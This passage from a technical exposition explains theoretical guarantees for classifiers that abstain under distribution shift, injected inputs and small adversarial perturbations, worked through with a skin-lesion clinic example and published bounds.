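Unlike temperature scaling, this kind of score can fix a ranking failure, because it can rank a grainy photograph below a sharp one with a smaller margin. It will do so only if the grainy photograph's features lie near those of earlier mistakes. If grain moves a melanoma into a region where the network was nearly always right about sharp photographs, the distance score will also be high. Heng and Soh measured whole curves, so their results do not show whether a threshold set on clean images would keep its risk or coverage.

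### Using the test inputs to find open questions

None of these repairs guarantees a limit on the error rate after a shift. A certified threshold guarantees one only while new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade prove a limit that holds however the inputs change. Their method is transductive, meaning it receives a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering any.

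They assume that one fixed rule $f$, from a known family of rules, gives the correct label for every training and test input. The predictor $h$ is a rule from the family that fits all the training labels. Other rules in the family usually fit them too, and may disagree with $h$ about the test inputs. If $V$ is the set of all rules that fit, the method chooses a probability $a_i$ of abstaining on each of the $n$ test inputs by solving

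$$\min_{a}\; \max_{g \in V}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[a_i\,\alpha + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)\}\Big]$$

where a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs $\alpha$. The system can work this out without knowing the correct rule or what has changed, because the formula uses only the training data, the test inputs and the family of rules.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and ten photographs in a batch show elderly skin, which was absent from training. One of the rules that fit the training data contradicts $h$ on all ten. Answering them could add 10 to the loss and abstaining adds 2, so the method abstains. In another batch of 90 photographs, some fitting rule contradicts $h$ on each photograph, but no rule contradicts it on more than one. Abstaining on all of them would add 18 to the loss and answering adds at most 1, so the method answers. A simpler method that abstained wherever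 the fitting rules disagreed would reject both batches. Kalai and Kanade point out that this simpler method can reject everything even when the inputs have not changed.

#### The bound

With two classes and $n$ training examples, the expected cost per test input is at most

$$\alpha\,|P-Q|_{\text{TV}} + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of training and test inputs. The total variation distance between them, $|P-Q|_{\text{TV}}$, is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they have no inputs in common. The family's VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for a threshold on a single measurement and 3 for straight lines that divide a plane.

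If a tenth of the clinic's new photographs are of a kind absent from training, and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.1. With $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit is $0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05$. The first term is the loss the clinic would incur if it knew exactly which photographs were new and abstained on those. The second is the usual loss from learning from a finite sample.

A sharper version of the bound helps when familiar inputs only become more common. Suppose elderly patients made up 5% of the training photographs and now make up 50%. The distance is 0.45, so the bound above is at least 0.09. But no kind of photograph has become more than ten times as common, so the sharper version drops the first term and multiplies the second by ten. With a million training examples, the bound falls to about 0.004.

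The bound is much less useful for the ageing camera. If every new photograph has visible grain and no training photograph does, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least $\alpha$, the penalty for abstaining on everything. The guarantee still holds, but a system that sent every photograph to the dermatologist would satisfy it.

Kalai and Kanade also prove a version for an attacker who sees the training data and then replaces some test inputs. The first term becomes $\alpha$ times the share of inputs replaced, again as if the system knew which inputs those were.

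#### Assumptions and cost

The bound requires a single rule that correctly labels every training and test input, with no label noise. The ragged borders violate this requirement because grain changed the most likely diagnosis for a lesion of a given appearance. If the same photograph could show either a mole or a melanoma, no fixed rule can always be right.

The algorithm also needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labels, including inconsistent ones. It calls this subroutine only polynomially many times in $n$, but each call is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for some simple families of rules. To answer a single new input, the system must rerun the whole procedure with that input added to a test batch. Kalai and Kanade do give a complete polynomial-time algorithm for linear regression, where the system predicts a number instead of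 a class.

### When someone inserts inputs into the stream

A clinic usually receives photographs one at a time. Goel and colleagues introduced a model of this case that lets an attacker insert any number of inputs among the ordinary ones. In each of $T$ rounds, the system receives an input without knowing whether it is an ordinary one, drawn from a fixed distribution, or one the attacker inserted. The system answers or abstains, then learns the correct label, which always follows the same rule.

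Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was ordinary. Abstentions on inputs that an attacker inserted don't count, because otherwise the attacker could cause unlimited errors by inserting difficult cases. A system that abstained on everything would still make an error on every ordinary input.

#### If the system knows the ordinary distribution

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, solve the easier case, in which the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Let $V$ be the set of rules still under consideration, and $\rho_k(V)$ the probability that rules in $V$ can label $k$ fresh ordinary inputs in every possible combination. The system measures the remaining ambiguity by

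$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the balance between mistakes and abstentions. For each new input, the system calculates how much ambiguity would remain if the label were positive and if it were negative. If both values exceed three quarters of the current ambiguity, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more.

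A mistake therefore reduces the ambiguity to three quarters or less. It starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and cannot fall below 1 while the correct rule is still in $V$, so after $M$ mistakes

$$1 \le \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M (1+\beta)^d, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad M \le \frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

Blanchard and colleagues also show that the system abstains on an ordinary input with probability at most $2/\beta$. With $\beta = T = 10{,}000$ and a VC dimension of $d = 1$, it makes at most 32 mistakes and, on average, at most two unnecessary abstentions, however many inputs the attacker inserts. The limit on mistakes is proportional to $d \log T$, an improvement on the $d^2 \log T$ that Goel and colleagues had proved.

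#### If it does not

In practice, the system has to learn what is ordinary from a stream that the attacker has already contaminated. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that this makes the problem harder. Even for some families with a VC dimension of 1, an attacker can force every method to make a number of errors proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

The proof can be illustrated with 10,000 inputs in 100 blocks of 100. Each block draws from its own set of 100 possible inputs, exactly one of which is positive, so what the system learns in one block doesn't help in the next. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the attacker inserts the others. The system can't tell which block is ordinary, so each abstention has a one in 100 chance of falling in that block and counting as an error. Until the positive input has appeared, the safest answer is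 "negative", which also has about a one in 100 chance of being wrong. Either way, the expected number of errors over 10,000 rounds is of the order of 100.

Edelman and Goel also gave a method for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. Its total errors grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, then covered every family of rules with a finite VC dimension $d$, with errors growing roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Blanchard and colleagues lowered this to $\sqrt{dT}$ and proved a matching lower bound. For 10,000 inputs, $T^{3/4}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100.

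| Ordinary distribution | Family of rules | Attacker can react to earlier rounds | Growth of total errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any with VC dimension $d$ | Yes | $d \log T$ | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Straight lines in a plane | Yes | about $T^{2/3}$ | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | Any with VC dimension $d$ | No | about $T^{3/4}$ for fixed $d$ | Yu and Blanchard |
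| Unknown | Any with VC dimension $d$ | No | $\sqrt{dT}$ | Blanchard and colleagues |

The improved method measures ambiguity by counting groups of past inputs whose labels the other inputs do not determine. It does not estimate frequencies, which an attacker could distort by inserting many copies of one input. Only a limited number of positions in any history can lead to abstention. Ordinary inputs arrive in random order, so the latest one is increasingly unlikely to be in such a position as the history grows.

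A designer can also accept more mistakes in return for fewer unnecessary abstentions, or the reverse. For any exponent $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, mistakes can grow as $T^\gamma$ and unnecessary abstentions as $d\,T^{1-\gamma}$, and no method can improve on both rates. If the attacker reacts to earlier rounds, Blanchard and colleagues have nearly matching results only for families with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

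These results describe how errors grow but don't predict how many will occur. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $d = 9$, the guarantee for the balanced method allows about 1,700 mistakes, while the lower bound requires only 0.3 errors in total. The number for a good method could be almost anywhere between these bounds.

The clinic also receives different feedback. In the basic model, the system learns the correct label after every round. Blanchard and colleagues extend their results to systems that learn it only after answering. At the clinic, the dermatologist provides a diagnosis only when the system abstains. To supply the feedback that either version assumes, someone would also have to check the photographs that the system answers.

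A system also gains nothing under this model by coping with grain. If the grainy photographs count as inserted, the system can abstain on all of them without penalty. If the camera makes every photograph grainy, there is no longer a fixed distribution of ordinary inputs.

### Small changes chosen to do harm

Kalai and Kanade's guarantee does not cover tiny changes designed to flip an answer, although their method may abstain on such inputs. Research on these changes usually requires a classifier to give the right label for every version of an image within a certain distance of the original. If the classifier may also abstain, researchers must decide how heavily to penalize an abstention.

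Counting every abstention as an error removes any benefit from abstaining. Making abstention free for every altered image would allow a system to reject photographs after a change too small to see, and ordinary sensor noise could then bring the clinic to a halt. Stratified robustness with rejection is a compromise in which the cost depends on the size of the change. If $x'$ is an altered version of $x$, the cost is

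$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system answers correctly} \\ c(\lVert x' - x \rVert) & \text{if it abstains} \\ 1 & \text{if it answers wrongly} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ falls as the change grows. The system's cost for $x$ is the highest it incurs on any permitted version.

For example, let $c$ fall steadily from 1 for an unchanged image to 0 for a change of 0.1. A system that answers correctly up to 0.05 and abstains beyond it has a loss of 0.5. One that starts abstaining at 0.02 has a loss of 0.8, and one that never abstains but gives a wrong answer at 0.08 has a loss of 1.

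This comes closer to what the clinic wants than a model that doesn't penalize abstention, because it requires the system to keep working under slight damage and allows abstention under heavy damage. It is also stricter than the clinic needs, since grain is random and will rarely be the most harmful pattern of its size. A gradient-based search can miss that pattern, so finding no failure this way does not prove that the system is safe.

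### How far the theorems are from deep networks

The theorem about the added class applies directly to deep ReLU networks, but only for inputs scaled up without limit. The guarantees for changed or inserted inputs cover more realistic cases but depend on the VC dimension. With 10,000 training examples, the second term of Kalai and Kanade's bound exceeds 1 once the VC dimension passes about 336, and the bound then provides no information. For common kinds of network, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, which is often in the millions.

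The calculations are also impractical. When the distribution is unknown, Blanchard and colleagues measure ambiguity with a sum over groups of up to $d$ past inputs. For $d = 10$ and 10,000 inputs, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ groups of ten. When the distribution is known, the measure avoids the contaminated history but requires the probability that a family of rules can label fresh inputs in every combination, which no one can calculate exactly for a large network.

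Kalai and Kanade mention that developers can replace the subroutine that finds the best rule with ordinary training, such as that of a neural network, but without the guarantee. The clinic could train a second network to match the first on sharp photographs and to disagree with it as much as possible on a batch of grainy ones. Disagreement on a photograph would mean that the training data don't determine its answer. An ensemble is a weaker check because its members fit the same data but aren't trained to disagree.
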